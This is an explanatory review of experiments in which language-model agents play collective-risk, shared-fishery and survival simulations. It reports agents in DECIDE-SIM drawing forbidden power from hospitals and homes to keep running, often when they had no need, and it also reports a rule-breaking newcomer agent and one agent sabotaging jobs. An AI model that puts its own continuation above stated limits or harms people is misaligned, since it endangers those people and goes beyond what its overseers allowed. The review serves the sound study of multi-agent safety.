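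| Model | Base prompt, p = 0 | Base prompt, p = 0.1 | Base prompt, p = 0.9 | Own payoff only, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0.1 | Own payoff only, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
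| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the base prompt, every model except Grok contributed close to the fair share at every positive risk level. Grok contributed far more, and the apparent rise in its contributions between 10% and 90% risk largely disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the experiment.

Gemini and Grok both reached the target in all 110 of their games. Across all risk levels, Gemini's players lost 21% of the available payoff, almost all of it by contributing when the risk was too low to justify it. Grok's players lost 80%. On average, their pool reached the target of 120 around round seven, and each player then contributed another 13 units with no benefit.

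Qwen reached the target in 2 of 110 games. It contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions during the first nine rounds, then nothing in 95% of those in the last round. All of its groups would have succeeded if every player had repeated its ninth move. At a 90% risk, its players could expect about 2.15 units each, roughly half of what they would have expected from contributing nothing in any round.

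GPT-5.6 Luna failed because it often skipped the last contribution when the other players' fair shares would have been enough to reach the target. Across all games with the base prompt, it skipped in 53% of these cases, compared with 2% of cases in which the target depended on its contribution. Skipping makes sense for one player, but six copies are likely to skip together. Luna's groups reached the target in 92% of games when they were exactly on pace before the last round, but in only 27% when they were ahead.

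### Contributions when there is no danger

Contributions stayed flat across the positive risk levels, but that alone doesn't prove that the models ignored the danger. A player that dislikes risk strongly enough might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40 and a 10% chance of nothing. Economists often assume that such a player's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its money, which makes losing everything intolerable. This player would pay the fair share at any positive risk if doing so secured the target.

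When the risk is zero, a contribution protects nobody, so neither that explanation nor concern for the group can account for contributing. The four models that still contributed gave about as much as they did when there was a risk, which suggests that they contribute by default.

The wording of the prompt explains only part of this default. Most of the zero-risk contributions remained after Huynh and colleagues removed the words about climate, disaster and what the group must do. When the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still contributed the fair share at a 10% risk. Only Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% to the fair share at 90%. The researchers tested one version of this instruction and never told the models to maximise the group's payoff, so part of the effect could come from having any clear goal.

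Removing the two hints about an equal split didn't significantly reduce any model's average contribution, and it nearly doubled Qwen's, from 18.4 to 34.8 units. Qwen's groups then reached the target in every game instead of none, which would look like a large improvement to a tester who measured only success. But their average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 because they contributed much more than necessary.

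### Correct answers alongside unchanged play

To check whether the models understood the stakes, Huynh and colleagues questioned one player in each of 150 self-play games. All the models answered every question about the rules correctly, though these only required copying numbers from the prompt. For a harder question, the player had to say whether it would get more cash on average by contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it.

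Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At a 10% risk, these models nearly always answered that contributing nothing would earn more. Yet the players that gave these answers contributed an average of 20.1 units at a 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing would earn more, whatever the risk, but still contributed 18 units.

The design of the experiment may explain some of this gap. The researchers asked each question in a separate call and never included the answer in the prompt for a later move. A player could therefore calculate correctly when questioned, then make its next decision without repeating the calculation. Only the question laid out the comparison. Huynh and colleagues suggest that questions may prompt calculation while requests to act bring out a default choice, but their data can't confirm this. A very cautious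 player could also answer correctly about averages and still prefer the safe option.

For a tester, the gap means that asking a model about the incentives is a poor substitute for watching it play.

### Partners that follow fixed rules

Self-play can't show whether Qwen's habit of skipping the last contribution was a mistake, because a copy that expected the other five to skip would have been right to do the same. Huynh and colleagues therefore had each model play with five scripted partners that always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group's average. They then checked all 59,049 possible sequences of moves to find the best response, which is the sequence that earns an agent the most given what the others do.

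When its partners always paid 2, Qwen paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last round in 47 of 50 games. In those 47 games, the group missed the target by 2 units. A final payment of 2 would have met the target and raised Qwen's expected payoff at every risk level tested, from 10% to 90%. At 90%, skipping that payment reduced Qwen's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, as calculated earlier.

The models contributed something in every one of the 1,000 scripted games, although contributing nothing was the best response in more than half of them. They played optimally in 186 games, and in all of those the best response was also the fair share. They did react to their partners, however. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed-amount partners. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained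 at most 5%, compared with 50% for a player that always chose the best response.

Some wasted contributions are understandable while a player is learning how its partners behave. But once the pool has reached 120, or can no longer reach it, contributing more is wasteful whatever the partners do. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost always stopped at that point, but Qwen and Grok did not. With partners that never contributed, Qwen put in another 12.1 units per game after success had become impossible, and Grok another 11.1. Poor arithmetic could explain some of this, because the players had to work out the pool's total themselves, but the other three models usually managed to do so.

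### How one shortfall sinks a mixed group

A default that works in self-play can fail in a group whose members run on different models. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in all 60 comparable games. When Qwen replaced one of the six, the group reached it in 11 of 30.

The failure comes from having no surplus. If six players each contribute 2 units per round, the pool holds 108 after nine rounds and needs all six final contributions to reach 120. If one player contributes nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118. Everyone moves at the same time, so the others can't see the shortfall and make it up. In mixed groups that had exactly 108 units before the last round, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1%.

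Groups that contributed more than necessary could absorb the loss. Five Claude players with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games, as did five Grok players with one Qwen player. One Grok player was enough to bring five Qwen players to the target in 25 of 30 games. But generous players also led other models to give less. Luna contributed 10.5 units beside five Grok players, compared with about 19 beside five players of any other model, and most of this reduction came before the pool was full. Claude and Gemini also contributed less beside Grok, mainly because they stopped once the group had reached its target.

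Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. Huynh and colleagues calculated that 298 of these 323 would have succeeded if Qwen had paid 2 units wherever it paid nothing in the last round. This suggests that one predictable habit caused most of the failures, but the calculation holds every other move fixed, so it can't show how the other players would have reacted.

### Which model spreads when operators copy success

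An operator that replaces agents that have low payoffs with copies of those that have higher payoffs may make a group less able to avoid disaster. To explore this, Huynh and colleagues used the average payoffs from their games to calculate which models would spread through imitation. In the calculation, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and may switch to the other's model. If the other's payoff is one unit higher, the chance of switching is about 73%. The calculation assumes that new models arrive so rarely that each one either takes over the population or disappears before the next appears.

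With a population of six, all the agents play in one group, and selection favours Qwen at every risk level tested. At a 90% risk, a population shaped by this selection would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone picked a model at random. With a population of 30, the agents play in randomly drawn groups of six. Gemini takes over almost completely at risks of 50% and 90%, and its groups always reach the target. At a 10% risk, selection still favours Qwen.

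Whether a single Qwen agent earns more than the Gemini agents around it depends on the size of the population. At a 90% risk, a Qwen agent grouped with five Gemini agents earned 9.52 units on average, and each Gemini agent earned 9.16. If those six agents are the whole population, Qwen does slightly better, even though six Gemini agents would have earned about 20 each. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent has only a 17% chance of being grouped with Qwen, so its average payoff is about 18.1, almost twice Qwen's. Gemini gains the advantage once the population reaches seven or eight.

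These outcomes were stable when Huynh and colleagues resampled their games, but they depend on which models are available. Without Qwen, Luna wins in the population of six. Without Gemini, Luna wins in the larger population at moderate and high risk. The payoffs also come from the base prompt, and Qwen's last-round behavior varied considerably with the wording. The results show that comparing agents only with their own teammates can reward the one that harms the team, but they don't support a general ranking of models.

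### Groups of up to 256 agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in ordinary language and then turned them into code. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and others for one that served the agent itself. The resulting programs then played in groups of 4 to 256 without further calls to the models.

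Their collective-risk game is milder than the one Huynh and colleagues used. In each of 20 rounds, a player earns 1 unit by not contributing, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. A group that fails in one round loses only that round's benefit and can succeed in the next. The game therefore tests whether agents can repeatedly coordinate to reach a threshold more than whether they prepare for a single catastrophe.

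For all three models, groups did best when about half the strategies came from prompts that favoured the group. Too many of these strategies led to unnecessary contributions, since only half the players need to contribute in the game. When most strategies were self-interested, results worsened faster in larger groups.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and type of prompt that earned other users more. The share of users who ended up with prompts that favoured the group was 18% with groups of four and 9% with groups of 64. The researchers scored each outcome from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest. Groups of four scored 57% and groups of 64 scored 23%, about what a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed.

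This is compatible with Huynh and colleagues' finding that selection worked better in a larger population. They enlarged the population while keeping groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population. Santos and Pacheco's model fits both results. In their model, cooperation did best in small groups drawn from a larger population, where each contribution is more likely to matter and successful groups can influence others.

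### Whether a fixed fair share is good enough

One could object that Gemini's fixed contribution is a sensible way to coordinate, and that a more responsive agent might do worse. Players who can't talk need a rule that each can work out alone, and an equal split is the obvious candidate. Gemini's groups earned the highest possible average payoff, or very close to it, at every risk level of 50% or more, while half of the human groups failed at 90%. Luna was more responsive, but it often caused its groups to fail by trying to withhold its last contribution when others could cover for it.

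The objection is persuasive for a group of identical agents facing a serious risk, but much weaker when the risk is low or the partners are unfamiliar. At a 10% risk, paying the fair share means giving up almost half of the available payoff. In mixed groups, paying only the fair share leaves no protection against a partner that skips a payment. A small surplus would provide that protection while reducing the payoff only slightly. With one Qwen partner and a 90% risk, each Gemini player earned an average of 9.16 units. If every Gemini player had made one extra payment of 2 units, and Qwen had still paid at least 18 in total, each Gemini player would have kept 18.

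The timing of contributions may also matter. Huynh and colleagues point out that in the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players that contributed less early on and made up for it later outcompeted players that always contributed their fair share. A player that waits can see what its partners have done before deciding how much the group still needs, although it can't make up a shortfall that first appears in the last round.

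Agents also need to know the target to calculate a fair share. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experiments in which people almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was unknown. Huynh and colleagues gave their models the exact target in every prompt, which makes the task easier for any agent that relies on dividing the total equally.

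## Testing restraint over a resource that can run out

In a collective-risk dilemma, the experimenter sets the danger, but agents that share a renewable resource can create it themselves. At a shared lake, each agent has to leave fish that it could have caught. If the group takes too much, less grows back, and the same catch then removes a larger share of what remains. Several years before researchers tested language models, they also saw that scarcity can turn agents against each other.

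### Learning agents before language models

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of small neural networks by trial and error to play a game called Gathering. Two players collect apples, which reappear after a fixed delay, and each can fire a beam at the other. A player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, but it leaves more apples for the shooter while the rival is gone. Agents became more aggressive when apples reappeared slowly. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more readily, probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later. The experiment shows scarcity leading to conflict, but the players could not cause scarcity through overuse, because the apples came back however many they took.

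*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a follow-up by Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), describes a game in which apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If agents strip an area, no apples grow there until the game resets. For about the first 900 training episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were still bad at finding them. Then the agents became good enough to strip the map in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

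The stock recovered after about 1,500 episodes because the agents had learned to use a beam to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time. This left fewer of them harvesting, but individual agents had not learned to take less. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents managed the resource much less sustainably. A healthy resource is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless a tester also checks which agents are still able to harvest it.

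### Five agents and one lake

The standard test for language models is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents play fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a public pasture, or factory owners whose production pollutes a river. All three settings use the same arithmetic.

Each month, every agent privately decides how much to take. The simulation carries out all the harvests at once, and if the agents ask for more than there is, it hands out units at random until none are left. It then reveals what everyone took, and the agents discuss the results in a group chat, where they can negotiate limits. Finally, whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of 100 units. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and yields nothing more. Runs stop after twelve months, but the agents know only that they should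 maximise their income over "many months", so they can't exploit a known last round.

The table shows how many tonnes of fish the lake holds at the start of each month under three patterns of fishing.

| Month | All take 10 | All take 11 | Four take 10, one takes 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 94 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 86 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 38 |
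| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If all five agents take 10 tonnes each, 50 remain and double to 100. If they take 11 each, only 45 remain and the lake recovers to 90, then to 70 the next month, then to 30. In the fourth month they try to take 55 tonnes again and empty the lake. Each agent has caught 33 tonnes instead of 30 after three months, but 39 instead of 40 after four. Agents that keep to 10 tonnes a month catch 120 each in a year.

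The damage roughly doubles each month, so one agent taking one extra tonne can empty the lake within six months. Correcting it early requires less restraint. When the lake holds 90 tonnes, the group can refill it in one month by taking 8 tonnes each. At 30 tonnes, they would have to take nothing for a month and then 2 tonnes each in the next.

A self-interested agent has reason to limit its catch only if it expects the fish to last. If its four neighbours take 10 tonnes each, it could take the remaining 60 and end the fishery. If w is the chance each month that fishing will continue for another month, taking 10 tonnes a month yields an expected total of 10 / (1 − w) tonnes, which is at least 60 when w is at least 5/6. An agent that expects its neighbours to empty the lake soon should use a lower w, and may do better to take the fish first. Agents that understand the lake perfectly can therefore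 still overfish it because they fear that others will.

### Which models preserved the resource

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting, always in self-play. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the resource lasted twelve months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
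| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

The other models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, failed in every run, usually in the first month. A single run changes a model's score in any one setting by 20 percentage points, so the ranking of the top three models means little. The differences between settings are harder to dismiss, because GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run but never preserved the pasture, even though both resources follow the same numerical rules. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because agents track only fish, whereas shepherds have to relate sheep to grass.

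Survival can also hide waste. GPT-4o's fishermen caught about 71 tonnes each over the year, out of a sustainable 120.

### Silence, a greedy newcomer and a reminder

To see how much discussion helped, the researchers removed it for four of the strongest models. Discussion clearly restrained individual harvests, since the share above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points without it. The evidence that discussion saves the resource is weaker, because average survival fell by only about a month, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's factory owners lasted 2.4 months without discussion and 9.2 months with it, but its fishermen lasted the full year either way. Qwen-110B's fishermen lasted longer without discussion.

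In another test, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them, told to make money, ignore the resource's future and break rules if necessary. The overall survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. All the fisheries survived, but none of the pastures or rivers did, whereas 20% of pastures and 40% of rivers survived without the newcomer.

The fishery may have withstood the newcomer because GPT-4o's fishermen normally left so many fish in the lake. If four agents take 6 tonnes each, a fifth can take 26 and a full lake will still refill. In one successful run, the newcomer made a large first catch and then cut back after talking with the others. The newcomer probably doesn't explain every failure. The rivers lasted only 3.4 months on average, so some must have collapsed before the newcomer's first harvest in month four.

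The most effective change was a sentence warning each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The warning lengthened average survival by four months across the models they tested. GPT-4o preserved the resource in all 15 runs.

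The sentence gives agents both the sustainable limit and the moral question, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The limit probably mattered a good deal. GPT-4o's fishermen raised their average catch from 71 to 117 tonnes, which is hard to explain by greater concern for the common good. More likely, agents that had been guessing cautiously now knew how much they could take.

### Do agents fail because they lack foresight?

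Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. They tested each model on four kinds of short problem: predicting next month's stock, choosing a harvest on its own, calculating the sustainable limit assuming that everyone took the same amount, and calculating it without that assumption.

Scores on all four tests predicted well how long a model's groups survived. The best predictor was the choice of harvest, which accounted for 92% of the variation in average survival time. But agents face almost the same decision in the first month of the simulation, so this test measures the failure more than it explains it. The other correlations are also hard to interpret, because stronger models tend to be better at both arithmetic and cooperation.

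Llama-3-70B's results are hard to reconcile with the foresight explanation. In the pasture problems, it predicted the next month's grass correctly 76% of the time. It calculated the sustainable limit correctly 97% of the time with the assumption of equal shares and 65% without it. Yet it never chose a sustainable harvest, and its groups destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run. Huynh and colleagues' players showed a similar gap between what they could calculate and how they played. Adding the universalization sentence made Llama-3-70B's lake and river last the full year, but its pasture still collapsed in the first month.

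A change of story can have a similar effect. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) kept the fishery's mathematical structure but changed the setting to a shared house where agents must remove rubbish before it makes the place unlivable. Eight of the eleven models lasted twelve months in every run, compared with three in the fishery. The researchers suggest that models work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. If so, many of the models that failed in the fishery could manage its dynamics but didn't when the task was to catch fish.

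Distrust could also cause a first-month collapse. The agents first harvest before any discussion, and one that expects its four neighbours to be greedy gains little by leaving fish for them. The collapse looks the same whether the agents failed to foresee the consequences of overfishing or foresaw them but expected the others to overfish. Giving more weight to future rewards can even encourage aggression, as it did in Leibo and colleagues' far-sighted agents.

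Foresight probably still helps. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats Piatti and colleagues' explanation and describes other work in which agents managed a resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which reviews related experiments, notes that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would give up nothing by doing so. The evidence best supports a narrower claim than the original, that many models don't use what they can calculate about the group when they choose their own harvest.

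### Reruns and newer models

Curvo and colleagues also repeated the original fishery with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as before. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months, while GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the universalization sentence and twelve with it.

The researchers then mixed the two models. A single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but cut back after its four DeepSeek-V3 partners proposed a limit, and all three groups with this mix lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one of three groups lasted the year. With three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. Strong partners did not always prevent collapse, as groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

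An agent that waits before defecting might do more damage than one that overfishes openly at the start. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) simulated agents that build trust before they begin to overuse a resource or mislead their partners, and found that uncooperative behaviour can quickly destabilise a group.

Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. His lake follows GovSim's growth rule, but each agent needs 7 units a round and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. Among groups that could not make laws, 72.5% still had a living lake and at least one active member after twelve rounds when the capacity stayed at 100, but only 52.5% got there without any agent dropping out. When the capacity shrank to 65, 20% of groups reached the end, with an average of about half an agent left per run. The shrinking lake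 could have fed all five agents for the twelve rounds, but only if they had saved some of the early surplus.

Extended reasoning raised the share of Rehm's groups that finished without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5% in the harshest version, where agents could make laws and the lake could no longer feed everyone. All of these successes involved removing members, so extended reasoning saved the lake partly by reducing the number of agents fishing, as the beam did in Perolat and colleagues' work.

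Uncertain growth may also make restraint harder. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the stock multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents without leaders lasted an average of 1.9 cycles, and none reached the sixth and final cycle. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents lasted one cycle. Elected leaders greatly improved survival. The same GPT-4o model had preserved GovSim's lake in every run, but the newer simulation changed both the group size and the growth rule, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

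Two of the original findings have held up. Models differ widely in how much restraint they show, and one careless member can ruin a group that would otherwise survive. The benefit of the universalization sentence also held up in a rerun, though mainly with models from 2024 or earlier. GovSim's survival rates are a poor guide to what current models will do, because newer models have been tested under different rules, and the rules strongly affect the results.

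### What twelve months can show

Twelve rounds is still the usual limit. Rehm kept that limit, as did *Theory of Scene* (2026), which removed both discussion and the universalization sentence. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also kept it and tested groups of three and five.

A year is long enough to reveal steady overuse, since taking even one extra tonne a month empties a full lake by month six. Rare lapses are much harder to detect. A group with a 2% chance each month of making a mistake that destroys the lake would have a 78% chance of lasting a year and about a 30% chance of passing all five runs of a GovSim test, but only a 9% chance of lasting ten years. Piatti and colleagues also set their models to pick the most likely output at each step, so their five runs may be more alike than five independent trials would be.

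Running the same simulation for longer would reveal more of these lapses, but it wouldn't make the problem harder. Once a group settles on 10 tonnes each, the lake returns to 100 tonnes every month, so the twelfth decision is much like the second. Shrinking the lake, varying its growth or replacing members would better test whether restraint lasts under danger.

Longer testing matters more if the agents change. Perolat and colleagues' agents kept their resource healthy for hundreds of episodes before they became skilled enough to destroy it, so a tester who had stopped early would have judged them safe. GovSim's models don't retrain during a run, but their memories grow, and an operator may later replace them with more capable versions.

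## Testing agents whose own survival is at stake

When the fish run out in a simulated shared lake, every agent loses its income at once. Other simulations eliminate agents one at a time while the rest continue, so an agent may have to choose between its own survival and someone else's. In the Energy Society, agents can revive others with their own energy. In DECIDE-SIM, Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, agents can keep running by taking power from hospitals and homes. In a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of agents gathering food on a grid, agents can kill a partner for its energy. The results look contradictory, as some agents gave away energy until they shut down, while others harmed people or partners to keep going.

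### An economy in which thinking costs energy

Hansen and colleagues charge their agents for every token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at each step. A call to a model costs

C = k · T · S^α,

where T is the number of tokens, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015, and α sets how much extra the larger models pay. With α at 0.5, the price per token rises with the square root of the size. Producing 10,000 tokens costs 0.015 × 10,000 × √4 = 300 units of energy for a model of size 4, and 0.015 × 10,000 × √9 = 450 for a model of size 9.

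Twelve jobs are available each day, each a multiple-choice exam question. A correct answer earns 200 units on an easy job, 500 on a medium one and 800 on a hard one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. At 10,000 tokens per job, the smaller model profits from medium jobs if it gets more than 60% of them right, while the larger one needs more than 90%. If two agents solve the same medium job, they receive 250 units each and both lose energy overall.

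Before choosing what to do, the agents recommend actions to one another, which also uses tokens. They can see their own last ten days and some of the others' recent history. The prompt describes staying active as the agent's main motivation and adds a goal, either to maximise its own energy or to maximise the group's total. Each of the five agents runs on a different model. Hansen and colleagues ran each version of the simulation five times, for up to 30 days. The table shows the results of the main experiment.

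| Model | Average days active, individual goal | Average days active, group goal | Share of actions spent donating, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Under the individual goal, Qwen3.5-9B used about 451 units a day, enough for roughly 10,000 tokens. It produced more than twice as many tokens as any of the three small models, and each token used 50% more units than theirs did.

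Under the group goal, almost all donations went to the two larger models, which each stayed active about five days longer. Among the donors, Gemma4-E4B shut down in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, although neither ever shut down under the individual goal. By donating, these agents lost running time for the benefit of others, so their behaviour counts as self-sacrifice. It is less clear whether they expected to shut down, and a donor might also have expected to be revived.

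The donations achieved little. The five agents' combined active time rose from an average of 109 days to 112, out of a possible 150. The donations may even have reduced the total energy that the agents were supposed to maximise. Qwen3.5-9B earned only about 36 units for every 100 it spent, and each donor gave up a day's work to make its gift. An agent that calculated the group's total payoff would probably have left Qwen3.5-9B switched off.

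### Cheaper thinking, fewer jobs and no discussion

Hansen and colleagues then changed one feature of the simulation at a time. When they set α to zero, the simulation charged every model 150 units per 10,000 tokens. All five agents stayed active for the full 30 days under both goals, and none donated. The agents apparently used donations to revive others rather than to even out wealth. But this change also lowered the charge for small models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of charging large models more.

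To create scarcity, the researchers cut the number of jobs from twelve to six. The three small models stayed active throughout under the individual goal. Under the group goal, agents kept donating, and Gemma4-E4B shut down in three of five runs instead of two. Two of the small models earned more than they spent under the group goal, which they had not managed with twelve jobs, possibly because a shorter list took less thinking. The scarcity was mild, since six jobs are enough for five agents that can each do one a day. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the group would cope with a real shortage of work.

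Without memory, agents took on more hard jobs. The share rose from about 38% to 57% under the individual goal and from 36% to 58% under the group goal, probably because agents could no longer see their earlier failures. Under the group goal, every model shut down in at least one run.

Removing the discussion kept agents running for much longer than donations did. Under the group goal, the combined time active rose from 112 days to 143, because agents no longer spent energy writing recommendations. But they also coordinated worse, with two or more agents choosing the same job about 21 times per run, compared with about 9 when they could talk. A tester who measured only survival would conclude that the discussion was harmful and miss that it helped agents divide up the work.

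In the last variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make one job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all, always under the individual goal. Agents had little to gain from sabotage because it took up their whole day and rivals could easily pick another of the twelve jobs. They could compete while giving up less by using the discussion. Agents with the individual goal more often recommended one job to several others while leaving themselves out, which would have made the others split the reward.

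### Surviving at other people's expense

In DECIDE-SIM, four copies of the same model each need 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. In the scarce version, each starts with 10 units and a shared battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the two abundant versions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units and can survive without taking anything. In every version, an agent can also take power from a forbidden grid, which gives 10 units at a time, most of the 12.5 it needs. The prompt warns that using the grid harms people and is a major ethical violation, but it also states that the agent's primary goal is to survive.

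Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models, with ten runs of each version. The table shows how often the four agents together used the grid in an average run and what share of them survived the scarce version. Nearly all agents survived the abundant versions.

| Model | Grid uses, 30 units each | Grid uses, 10 units each | Survival, 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
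| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

The models that used the grid most used it significantly more often when power was short, but six of the eleven models didn't change significantly. Even the heaviest users did most of their harm without needing to. Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents took about 247 units per run from the grid when they already had more than enough. Under scarcity they took 360, although the group was only 10 units short and the battery could have covered that.

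Some agents seem to have misjudged how much danger they were in. In one log, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had 16 units on turn 5, already enough to reach the end, but it called its power "dangerously low" and then used the grid.

The most restrained models often died, mainly because they failed to divide the battery equally. Early in one run, a Claude 3.5 Haiku agent took 2 units, half a unit less than it needed, to leave plenty for the others. By turn 5 the battery was empty, and the agents were still proposing fair ways to share it. If a tester ranked these models by survival alone, the three that did the most harm to people would tie for first.

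### Whether one defector leads others to defect

The logs contain some signs that defection spreads. In a scarce run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill, one agent used the grid on turn 3, while the battery still held 2 units. The others tried a few times to negotiate, then began using it too. In an abundant run with the same model, three of the four agents tried to negotiate when the battery was empty, and one offered to share power if the others stayed away from the grid.

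The battery ran out at about the time the first agent defected, so the others may not have defected because of its example. Identical models facing the same shortage may reach the same decision one after another. When one of the later defectors explained its decision, it mentioned the empty battery and its own need to survive, but not the first defector. Before using the grid, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did note that another agent had already used it, but it too was worried about its power.

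Mohammadi and Yavari present these logs as illustrations and didn't run a separate experiment on imitation. To test for it, a researcher could script one agent to use the grid early in half the runs, keep the battery at the same level in every run, and compare how the other three agents behave. The result matters for safety because removing the first defector could protect the group if defection is contagious, but if all the agents are responding to the shortage, another will soon defect.

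### Messages about guilt

To make the agents behave better, Mohammadi and Yavari added what they call an Ethical Self-Regulation System. It keeps a guilt score for each agent, which rises by 10 points when the agent uses the grid and then falls by one point a turn. While the score is high, the agent's prompt includes a statement that the agent feels strong guilt and wants to put things right. A similar satisfaction score rises when an agent gives or receives power or spends time at the shared discussion table. In some runs, the agent also keeps a written memory of its past violations.

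The researchers tried the system on two of the models that had used the grid most. They also tested a simpler alternative, telling agents at the start that they would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing. The table shows average grid uses per run under scarcity.

| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Description of feelings in the prompt | 8.5 | 20.8 |
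| Full system | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Full system with memory | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction messages only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt messages only | 8.8 | 8.9 |

The guilt messages accounted for most of the effect. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the description in the prompt did almost as well as the full system, and in the version with 30 units each it did better than the system with both models. The system therefore has a clear advantage over the description only for Qwen 2.5 72B under scarcity. In every version, the description also led to about as many transfers of power between agents as the system, or more.

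When guilt was described in advance, some agents planned to use the grid first and make up for it later by giving power to another agent. The scoring system makes this kind of planning harder because its message appears only after a violation, but that also means it can't prevent the first one. With memory added, Qwen 2.5 72B's agents averaged about one grid use each, as would be expected if most of them stopped after their first message. If a single violation could do serious harm, an operator would need something that acts earlier, such as blocking access to the grid.

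### Killing a partner or abandoning a task

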